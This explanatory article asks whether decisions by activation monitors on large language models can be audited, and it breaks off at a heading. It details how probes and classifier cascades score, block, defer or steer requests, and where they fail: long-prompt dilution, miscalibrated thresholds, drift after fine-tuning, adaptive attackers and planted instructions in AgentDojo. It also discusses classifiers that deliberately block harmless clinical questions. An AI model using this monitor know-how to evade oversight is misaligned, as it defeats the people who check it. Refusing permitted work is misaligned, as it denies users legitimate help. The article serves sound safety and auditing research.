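# Whether decisions triggered by activation monitors can be audited by regulators and users

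## How an activation monitor blocks, defers or steers

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads an artificial intelligence model's internal numbers as the model runs and uses them to score the text for some property, such as harmful intent. Companies that run large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chat assistants) use these monitors to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks or weapons. When the score crosses a limit, the surrounding system can block the request, defer it to another model or a person, or steer the model by altering its internal numbers so that it answers differently.

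Two papers from January 2026 describe systems of this kind in detail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) covers monitors for Google's Gemini models, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) covers Anthropic's safeguard for its Claude models.

Auditing a decision means checking it afterwards. An auditor can ask a human moderator for the reason and compare it with the rules, but a monitor produces a number instead of a reason. Whether a regulator, an outside auditor or the affected user can use that number depends on how the system calculated it and what the system did next.

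### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. This list is called the activation. It depends on context, so the token "dose" gets different numbers in a question about cough syrup than in a question about poisoning. The model learns how to compute these numbers during training, and nobody assigns a meaning to each one. If a property such as harmful intent appears in the activation, it appears as a pattern across many numbers.

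The commonest activation monitor is the probe. To build one, developers collect texts, label each as harmful (1) or harmless (0), run them through the model and store the activations. They then fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activation, while the model itself stays as it was. A linear probe, the simplest sort, has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

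Here x is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. The term w·x is the sum of the activation's numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1. Engineers call z the logit, and a logit of zero gives a score of 0.5. Fitting adjusts w and b until the scores on the labelled examples are as close as possible to the labels. The result looks like a probability, but a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of such requests are harmful unless someone has checked this on data resembling live traffic.

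Probes are attractive because they use activations the model has already computed, so they add very little computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized LLM monitors. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model.

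A request has many tokens, so a probe of this kind produces many scores, and the system needs a rule for combining them. The choice of rule can change the final score a lot, even when the text and the weights stay the same. For example, if the first nine of ten tokens have a logit of −2 and the last has a logit of 3 (invented numbers), the mean is −1.5, which gives a score of 0.18. The maximum is 3, which gives 0.95. A running average that adds half of each new logit to half of the old average ends at about 0.5, which gives 0.62.

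Some newer probes learn the combining rule together with their other parameters. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, give their probe a small memory that it updates at every token, so each score also reflects earlier messages. In one harmful request traced token by token, the score starts near zero, climbs, and triggers the flag at the first token above the threshold. They want the score to drop if the model refuses, so that a harmless reply to a harmful request can go through.

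People choose the threshold, and that choice is a policy decision. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They gave false alarms on everyday prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on "hard negatives" (harmless security questions that resemble attacks) a weight of 2. A given false alarm rate on hard negatives therefore counted one twenty-fifth as much as the same rate on everyday prompts. They state this openly and regard an occasional false alarm on a hard negative as acceptable.

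How quickly the system acts depends on where the probe runs. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library that can run a probe on the path that generates text, where it can abort a request before the next token, or beside that path, where it only observes and adds no delay. Operators can set a time limit for a probe on the generation path and choose in advance whether a request continues or fails if the probe exceeds it. If they choose failure, a user can lose an answer even though no score crossed a threshold.

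### An invented case: the overdose question

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A hospital doctor is treating a patient who has taken an overdose, and asks an AI assistant for the drug's lethal dose. A real activation has thousands of entries. This one has three, and it stands for the whole request:

x = (0.9, −0.4, 1.2), w = (1.1, 0.5, 0.8), b = −0.9

w·x + b = 0.99 − 0.20 + 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.85

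score = sigmoid(0.85) = 0.70

The operator has set two thresholds. The system passes requests that score below 0.30 to the main model, blocks those that score above 0.90, and defers the rest to a reviewer, a second language model that reads the text itself. The doctor's question scores 0.70, so it goes to the reviewer, which returns the verdict "harmful". The system then hands the question to a weaker model, which answers it.

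This is a false alarm, but an understandable one, because a poisoner could type the same sentence. The outcome also depends on two thresholds that the doctor knows nothing about. If the upper threshold had been 0.65, the system would have blocked the question without review, and if the lower one had been 0.75, the main model would have answered it.

Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related handoffs by about 85% in the company's own tests. Health professionals now get more help with clinical tasks, but toxicology questions still go to a less capable model, and a question about a lethal dose on a hospital ward is both clinical and toxicological. The classifier also still stops a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely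 harmless. Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems but does not say whether any of them reads activations.

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the current Fable 5.2, the apps notify the user that the model has switched and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Developers who use the model's API also receive the category of the classifier that blocked the request, according to Anthropic's billing guide. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, are blocked with no substitute answer. Because the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

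### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The Gemini study concerns requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their probes on activations from a single layer in the middle of the model. Cybersecurity experts had labelled the short attack prompts and the short hard negatives.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a probe trained only on short prompts can fail badly on long ones. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long stretches of code, because averaging diluted the signal from the few tokens that mattered. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88%. Training on long prompts fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive.

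So the team changed how the probe combines information across tokens instead. In the selected design, a small neural network first transforms each token's activation. The probe then computes weighted averages over sliding windows of ten tokens and uses the highest as its score. This keeps a long prompt from diluting the signal from a short harmful passage, and the share of missed long-prompt attacks fell to 3%.

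The selected probe can work alone or in a cascade, where a cheap monitor screens everything and sends doubtful cases to a more expensive one. As in the hospital case, the cascade passes an input if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above an upper one. Between the two thresholds, a prompted LLM's verdict replaces the probe's. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as an LLM monitor. Deferring 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the error below that of either component alone, and a cascade of this type beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the price. However, the error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking of designs with similar results.

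They also note that the study covers only one kind of misuse and looks only at what users send, so it leaves open whether a probe could tell that an answer should stop halfway. Their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They write that the findings "informed" the probes Google deployed, which is a weaker claim than saying Google deployed the selected design. Google may also have changed the deployed probes since January 2026.

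### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is named after a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with, which the company uses to generate training examples. The previous generation checked questions and answers separately, and attackers exploited this by, for example, having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues fixed this with an exchange classifier, an LLM that reads each answer together with its question. It was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they looked for a check that used little compute to run before it.

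The monitor is a linear probe that, unlike the Gemini probe, reads every layer of the model. Probes that read fewer layers performed worse. Training averages the logits over 16 tokens so that one stray token cannot cause a whole conversation to be classified as harmful. It also gives more weight to the tokens at which the probe is most confident of harm, so that the probe can rate the innocent opening of a conversation as innocent even if the conversation later becomes harmful. In production, a running average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

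The probe screens all traffic. When its score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

An auditor would have to know that the probe has slightly more than half of the weight in Anthropic's final decision, whereas in Google's Gemini cascade the reviewer alone settles a doubtful case. For example, the doctor's question has a probe logit of 0.85. If the final cut is at 0.5 (an assumption for this example), the request goes through only if the classifier returns a logit below about −1.04, which is a harm score below 0.26. A harm score of 0.40 leans towards "harmless" but would not be enough, and an auditor who saw only the classifier's verdict would find the outcome baffling.

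Cunningham and colleagues tested the system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Out of 100,000 exchanges that makes about 5,500 escalations and 50 flags. Their comparison with earlier designs looks like this:

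| Design | Compute relative to the previous generation | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two LLM classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The new system clearly uses less compute, but how much it improves refusals depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38%, the published figure for the first Constitutional Classifiers of 2025. Compared with their rebuilt version of the previous generation, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused slightly fewer queries than the final one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added compute at about 1% and describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless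 queries. In the paper, it is the share of all queries refused, including any correct refusals.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the LLM classifiers did, and they list false alarms among the topics for future work. Both limits concern people like the doctor. Some 1,700 hours of attempted break-ins turned up one serious vulnerability, and they state that no defence is perfectly robust.

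The two-stage design has since spread to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and an LLM classifier that decides jointly with the probe whether to block. On most interfaces, a flagged request then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic still expects the classifiers to stop some harmless work and calls this a deliberate margin of caution. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

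Developers paired probes with LLMs because probes alone were less accurate, but the pairing may not last. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI report that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in test conversations, while an LLM reading the same text caught 72.7%. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. If other companies get similar results, some will be tempted to drop the LLM, which is the only part of the system that works in words.

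### Steering

Blocking and deferring act on the request. Steering acts on the model in the middle of its work:

x' = x + αv

To steer the model, the system multiplies a fixed list of numbers v, the steering vector, by a strength α and adds the result to the activation x. The remaining layers continue from x' = x + αv as if the model had computed it. A common way to obtain v is to average the activations over texts that show some trait and subtract the average over texts that lack it. A positive α pushes the model's answers towards the trait, and a negative α pushes them away.

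Suppose the operator in the hospital case uses the probe's weights with the signs reversed, v = (−1.1, −0.5, −0.8), and sets α to 0.5. The activation becomes x' = (0.35, −0.65, 0.8). The probe's logit is now −0.20, and its score falls from 0.70 to 0.45. The answer may be vaguer or more guarded, but nobody can tell from v which sentence will change. Anyone who recomputed the score from a log that held only x' would get 0.45 instead of the original 0.70.

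Users can easily notice a block. They can also tell that another model has taken over if the operator announces the handoff, and otherwise a change in quality or style may reveal it. Steering is harder to detect because the user still gets a fluent reply from the expected model, and would need the unsteered reply for comparison to notice that anything was missing. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic planned to use steering vectors, among other means, without telling users. The software developer Ready objected at the time in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic replaced the hidden measures with a visible handoff after an outcry that the blogger Willison recorded.

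### Where the opacity lies

In principle, everything in the hospital case can be inspected. An engineer with access can print the activation, the weights and both thresholds, recompute the 0.70 to any precision, and see that the first entry added 0.99 to the total and the third 0.96. But nobody knows what the first entry stands for, so this breakdown doesn't give a reason for the decision. The problem is worse with larger probes. A linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B has 188,416 weights, based on figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

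Training a probe discards the reasons behind its labels. Alfano and colleagues had an LLM label each passage by working through a fixed chart of policy questions, and they used a label only if every branch still open led to the same result. Each training example therefore had something like a line of argument behind it, but the probe was trained only on the resulting 1 or 0. Anthropic's constitution is likewise a readable set of rules, but the probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested was trained on the scores that another classifier had given to examples made from those rules. A request can therefore score 0.70 without anyone being able to name the rule behind it.

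There may be no reason for choosing a particular probe beyond its test results. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They also used an automated search to try about 2,500 designs. Late in that search, the best programs contained comments about ideas the researchers found hard to understand, such as "Holographic Attention".

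An LLM reviewer can write an explanation if its operator asks for one, but it would explain the reviewer's own verdict, not the probe score of 0.70 that triggered the review. A request that the probe blocks outright never reaches a reviewer.

### A record, an explanation, a means of contest

Some people who want such decisions to be open to audit want a record of each one. For the doctor's question, the record would contain the request, the versions of the model and the probe, the score, the thresholds, the reviewer's verdict and the name of the model that answered. An auditor can use this record to check whether the system worked as its operator configured it, which it did in this case, even though it was wrong about the doctor.

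Others want an explanation of what in the question led to the handoff, such as "The user asked for a lethal quantity and gave no sign of a clinical setting." With that explanation, the doctor would know what to add, and a regulator could ask whether the missing detail ought to matter. A list of activations and weights doesn't provide such an explanation, and a plausible one written afterwards may have nothing to do with how the monitor computed the score.

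The doctor can contest a decision only if some person or procedure has the power to change the result when the doctor replies that there is a patient on the ward. The doctor does not strictly need an explanation, because the fact that the patient is real counts against the verdict whatever produced it. The doctor does need to know that a decision took place, which a notice of the handoff provides and silent steering does not. The reversal must also come in time to help the patient, though one that comes a week later may still lead the operator to move a threshold.

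## The view that records and measured error rates are enough

The record of the hospital case cannot show how often the system makes mistakes like the one it made about the doctor. People who think records can be enough therefore also require that someone has measured the monitor's error rates. They treat the monitor as a measuring instrument, like a blood test. An auditor can check a blood test without knowing why the sample gave a particular number, by finding out which machine produced the result, when a technician last calibrated it, and how often it is wrong about patients of this kind.

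For the doctor's question, such an audit would supplement the record with test results that show how many harmless requests of the same kind go to the weaker model.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar view for medical software in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) set out his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before replying to it. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and have given lithium for half a century although nobody is sure why it steadies mood. They rely on these drugs because they work. If an opaque model is more accurate than a transparent one, choosing the transparent one means accepting more errors, and in medicine errors injure people. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients can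 expect another benefit that makes up for the risk.

A convincing explanation can also be false. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from women with cancer, because a plausible, clearly stated theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from returning. It took clinical trials to show that the theory was wrong.

The reasons people give for their decisions are not much more reliable. Zerilli and others, cited by Hatherley and colleagues, observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A human moderator who turned the doctor away could give a reason, but an auditor could not be sure it was the real one.

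London's argument would be much weaker if developers could keep the accurate model and attach a trustworthy explanation to it. The usual method is post-hoc explanation, in which a second program estimates which features of the input drove the output. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods do not deliver what clinicians want. According to McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, their point is that nobody can reliably tell whether such an explanation concerns the individual patient or the model's behaviour in general. Some bad explanations are easy to spot, such as a heat map for a collapsed lung that highlights the shoulder. But if the software gives "history of suicidality" as the reason for a predicted suicide risk, no one can verify that this history matters to the patient's present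 state. An explanation of the doctor's score that read "asked for a lethal quantity" would be just as plausible and as hard to check.

Explanations can even make people worse at noticing errors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi cited an experiment where people caught fewer obvious mistakes when a model displayed its formula than when it displayed nothing. Ghassemi wants doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population. That is close to the instrument view, although Ghassemi would keep explanations as a tool for the people who audit models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, lists instability and limited fidelity to the model among the failings of current explanation methods.

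Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that better accuracy does not guarantee better outcomes, though they accept that opaque systems may have a place in medicine. Someone has to interpret the output and act on it, and experts tend to reject advice from algorithms they find opaque, even when the advice is good. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that transparency reduces accuracy.

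*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends explanations that only approximate what the model did. Its concessions include a finding that explanation tools produce reassuring output even for untrained models. But it cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the software showed heat maps. The radiologists became more likely to follow the software when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

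The radiologists could use a heat map because they had the same X-ray and were free to disagree. Nobody is in that position when a probe blocks a request on its own. But the gap between accuracy and outcomes also applies to activation monitors. A monitor could detect dangerous requests very well and still do harm if the people it wrongly stops are mostly hospital doctors who need an answer quickly. The operator therefore has to test the monitor on the people it will affect and for the action it will trigger. Published quality figures for probes usually don't come from such tests.

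### A good ranking is not yet a good alarm

Developers often report a probe's quality as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing probes, but it does not describe any actual decision made with one.

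A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every harmful case at the threshold where it is used. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that every harmful case scores higher than 90% of the harmless cases and lower than the remaining 10%. The AUROC is 0.90. If the threshold is set so that only 5% of harmless cases trigger an alarm, every harmful case scores below it and the monitor catches none of them.

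Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found something very similar in practice. Gao, who works at Alibaba Cloud, argues that an operator deploys an alarm policy, which consists of a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold that sets off some action. Testing one requires the developer to fix eight things:

- what the monitor predicts
- what a rival without access to activations could see at the same moment
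- which cases count as the same, so that copies do not turn up in both training and test data
- when the monitor reads the score
- the unit on which a false alarm counts, such as a message or a whole task
- what the monitor has to beat
- the data and the rule that set the threshold
- the costs

Gao applied this scheme to four settings. In each, Gao chose thresholds using separate harmless cases, aiming to keep the false alarm rate to at most 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and kept the thresholds fixed during the test.

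| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| LASR | Whether a small Llama model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an attacker's planted instruction | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold possible | No threshold possible |

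The monitors in the first two rows use both activations and text, while those in the last two use only activations. Gao had required at least 80% detection at both settings, and no monitor achieved this. The 80% threshold was Gao's choice rather than an industry standard, so the detection rates are more informative than the failure to meet it.

AgentDojo is a test environment in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. Gao's agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and attempted each case ten times. In 38 cases, it did what the attacker wanted at least once. The monitor read the activations just after the agent had taken in the planted text and before its next step. The monitor with the AUROC of 0.92 averaged activations over the whole request and ranked individual attempts well. But at the 5% setting, no attempt in the test scored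 above its threshold, so it caught none of the 38 cases and raised no false alarms.

Other AgentDojo monitors erred in the opposite direction. Gao's main activation monitor, which reads only the last token, had a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, but it produced 14 in 75 cases, or 18.7%. The monitor that combined activations with text produced 15, or 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been below two in a thousand. Gao concludes that the populations differed.

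An auditor who checked only the records would have found nothing wrong, because the code and thresholds were exactly the ones Gao had declared. But the false alarm rate was nearly twice the intended rate, and only measuring it on new cases could reveal this.

The AgentDojo test produced 38 positive cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so Gao labels the evidence insufficient. The test also counts ten attempts as one case, which makes it a stress test for systems that retry. A system that runs each task once would have different rates. In the first two settings, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 37.8% to 64.2% and from 61.3% to 71.9%, so the study doesn't show that activation monitors fail in general. Detection rose even though a model computes its activations from the input, so in principle they can't add information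 to it.

Choosing monitors by AUROC can also favor one that performs worse at the false alarm setting in use. In the LASR setting, Gao retrained a monitor to perform well at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81.1% of cases instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results by then and treats the finding as exploratory. A similar attempt for the 5% setting made detection worse.

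### False alarms add up over a task

A false alarm rate means little until someone says what it is a rate of. Suppose the hospital's assistant works through a task in ten steps, looking up the patient's record, searching guidelines and so on, and a monitor checks each step. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, it leaves a given step alone with probability 0.95. If the steps are independent, it leaves all ten alone with probability 0.95¹⁰, which is about 0.599. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

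1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.401

or about 40%. For five steps it is 22.6%, and for twenty it is 64.2%. To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the operator would need a rate per step of about 0.5%.

False alarms at different steps of a task are seldom independent. If the drug's name sets off the monitor, it may well do so at every step where the name occurs, which concentrates the alarms in a few tasks. The rate per task can therefore be anywhere from 5%, if the alarms are as concentrated as possible, to 50%, if no task has more than one. Where a system falls in that range cannot be determined from the rate per step, so the operator has to count the tasks with false alarms. An auditor learns very little from a reported rate of "5% false alarms" unless the company says whether it is per step or per task.

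### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The operator also has to show that the limit holds for future cases, not only for those in the test. A simple way to choose a threshold is to run the monitor on m harmless cases and use the highest score. But if all m cases happened to score low, the threshold would be too low, and more than 5% of future harmless cases would exceed it.

For that to happen, every one of the m cases must have come from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless cases. If the cases are independent, the probability is at most 0.95ᵐ. To have 95% confidence in the limit, the operator needs this probability to be no more than 0.05:

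0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59 independent harmless cases, which give a 4.8% probability of a bad threshold, compared with 5.1% for 58 cases. A false-alarm limit of 10% needs 29 cases. Gao had 23 in the ST-WebAgentBench setting, so the table shows no threshold there. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, but Gao does not count that as a success.

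More cases allow a less extreme threshold. With 100 harmless AgentDojo cases, Gao could use the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit. By the same formula, a stricter limit of 0.05% needs about 6,000 independent harmless cases. A company with millions of users can easily get that many, but an outside auditor would have to collect them, which is hard.

Fifty-nine messages from one conversation do not count as 59 independent cases, and neither do 59 rewordings of one question. The guarantee also covers only future cases from the same population as the test cases, and that condition seems to have failed in AgentDojo. It limits only false alarms, so a threshold can meet the limit without detecting anything.

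### What a flag means when harm is rare

Most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even when its false alarm rate is very low. For example, a monitor might catch 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, it will flag 80 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 14% of its flags will be correct.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, which is not a property of the monitor at all:

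| Harmful requests per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 62% |

These figures are all assumptions, but the pattern holds for any screening test, including tests for rare diseases. An auditor who knows only the two error rates can't tell the doctor how likely a flag is to be right, because that also depends on what share of requests are harmful, which someone has to estimate.

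False alarms are easier to check than missed cases. Reviewers can read all 580 flagged requests and count the harmless ones, provided they can tell which are which. The 20 harmful requests that the monitor missed are among more than 999,000 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would contain, on average, 0.2 missed cases. Auditors therefore have to estimate the detection rate from planted test attacks. Real attackers may behave differently from those tests because, unlike harmless users, they have a reason to look for wordings that get through. A measured false alarm rate is therefore likely to be more reliable than a measured detection rate, which helps the doctor more than it helps a regulator who worries about weapons.

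### A calibrated monitor can go stale

A monitor's error rates are measured on a particular model, and companies change their models often. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how an unchanged probe performs after its model changes.

Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or prompts that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and scored their activations with the original probes. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others used fine-tuning, which trains the model further, in this case with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. With six layers and five training runs for each probe, this came to 2,520 comparisons.

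| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Duan regards a probe that scores below 0.70 as unusable. Quantization never lowered a probe's score below that threshold, but fine-tuning did in about one comparison in seven. Duan suggests that quantization tends to preserve the model's activations because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning can change the activations freely.

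Results varied as much between monitors as between updates. Probes for personal information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of comparisons, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for prompts that call for refusal. Fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probes fairly stable, so developers can't assume that retraining a behaviour ruins the monitor for it.

AUROC understates the damage here too, and an operator who watched only AUROC might well have concluded that little had changed. For harmful requests, the median loss of AUROC was only 0.024, but at a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of harmful requests that the probe caught fell by a median of ten percentage points.

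The damage was repairable. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still in the activations but in a different direction. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a mapping that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. In a trial of 216 comparisons, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them by a lenient standard, which required only that the probe regain half of its loss or rise above 0.70. Recovery was often nearly complete, however. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, against an original 0.855.

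Both models are small by the standards of 2026, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Duan does not claim that the results carry over to other models. Still, it is hard to see how an operator could rely on error rates measured before a model was fine-tuned. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. For an audit, the date of the last calibration matters as much as its result, and the record has to show which version of the model the calibration covered. A mapping used to repair a monitor becomes part of that monitor, so it needs to be tested too.

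Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to avoid the problem by building monitors that do not depend on one model's internal coordinates. They run a fixed set of several hundred example texts, called anchors, through each model. They describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. A text may resemble the same anchors in two models even if their internal numbers are quite different, so a probe trained on these angles in one model can run on another without new labels.

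On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above the chance level of 50%. In safety monitoring, the AUROC fell from 94.9% to 86.4% on one dataset and from 87.5% to 83.6% on another. The anchored probes were also more robust than ordinary ones when Bakker and Louizos repeated a test of Duan's kind. But some transfers failed. A probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would turn out correct did little better than chance on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model itself worked well. Losses at a fixed false alarm rate of 10% were also larger than one would expect from the AUROC. A portable probe may reduce the need for labelling and retraining, but an auditor can't assume that a threshold certified on one model will work as well on the next.

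### Whether an average can justify a particular decision

The main objection to the instrument view is that the doctor is complaining about a single decision. Even if the operator has done everything right, with a certified threshold, a recent calibration and a published false alarm rate of 0.05%, the doctor's case is still one of the 500 false alarms. The statistics show that such mistakes are rare, but not that it was reasonable to treat this doctor as a suspect.

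McCradden and colleagues argue that even a perfectly reliable system covers only some of what a good decision has to take into account. In their invented example, a woman has managed chronic pain with opioids for more than ten years without trouble. After an operation, software rates her as at high risk of addiction. The physician knows the software is widely used, assumes her account is unreliable, and refuses the prescription. The software may be well tested, but the physician has let its score override the best evidence about her, which is her own history.

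A defender of the instrument view can answer that every judgement about an individual rests on generalisations. A moderator who turned the doctor away because the question "gave no sign of a clinical setting" would be relying on a belief about people who ask such questions, probably without having counted them. Stating a reason does not make that belief true. Checking the belief requires measurement, and if it is false, the decision is unjustified however well the reason is written.

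The defender can also deny that the view supports what happened to the woman. A positive result on a screening test for a rare disease is a reason to test again, and no competent doctor would operate on that result alone. If only 14% of flags are correct, the measured error rates are a reason not to treat a flag as final. A sound procedure would combine the score with the evidence of the woman's ten years without trouble.

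An auditor must still decide which average applies to the doctor, because the rate for all users may be much lower than the rate for hospital staff. In AgentDojo, Gao found that a text-based monitor at the 5% setting raised false alarms in 2.7% of cases overall but in 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. Under the instrument view, the solution is to measure each group separately, but this can require many cases. Certifying a 5% limit for twenty professions takes at least 59 independent harmless cases from each, or 1,180 in all. A 0.05% limit takes about 120,000 in all, and hospital toxicologists may never send enough requests to make up their share.

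## The view that a monitor must give its reasons

Measuring each group separately works only if someone knows which groups to measure. Toxicologists are an obvious choice once a doctor has complained, but a monitor may also treat people differently in ways nobody thought to check. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, turned activations of the small open model Qwen3-8B into short descriptions in words. With these descriptions, the model named a writer's native language more accurately than it did from the writer's essay. The activations therefore contain information about who is writing, and a probe for harmful intent could learn to use it. The probe's overall error rates might look fine even if it blocked speakers of one language far more often than others. An auditor who only measured error rates would have to guess that language mattered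 in order to find the problem.

People who want monitors to give reasons worry about verdicts that are right on the wrong grounds. Šekrst and Geld (2026) give the example of Clever Hans in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Hans was a horse in Berlin that appeared to do sums by tapping its hoof, and a commission of experts vouched for the performance. Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was responding to the questioner's posture. In 2019, Lapuschkin and others found an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on many of the horse pictures. Good test results can't rule out reliance on such a cue if the test contains it too.

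A reason is useful to the doctor or a regulator only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually drove the score. Supporters of this view accept that a plausible explanation can be false. They reply that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, can produce explanations that people can test by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the score changes accordingly.

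### GAVEL and its named elements

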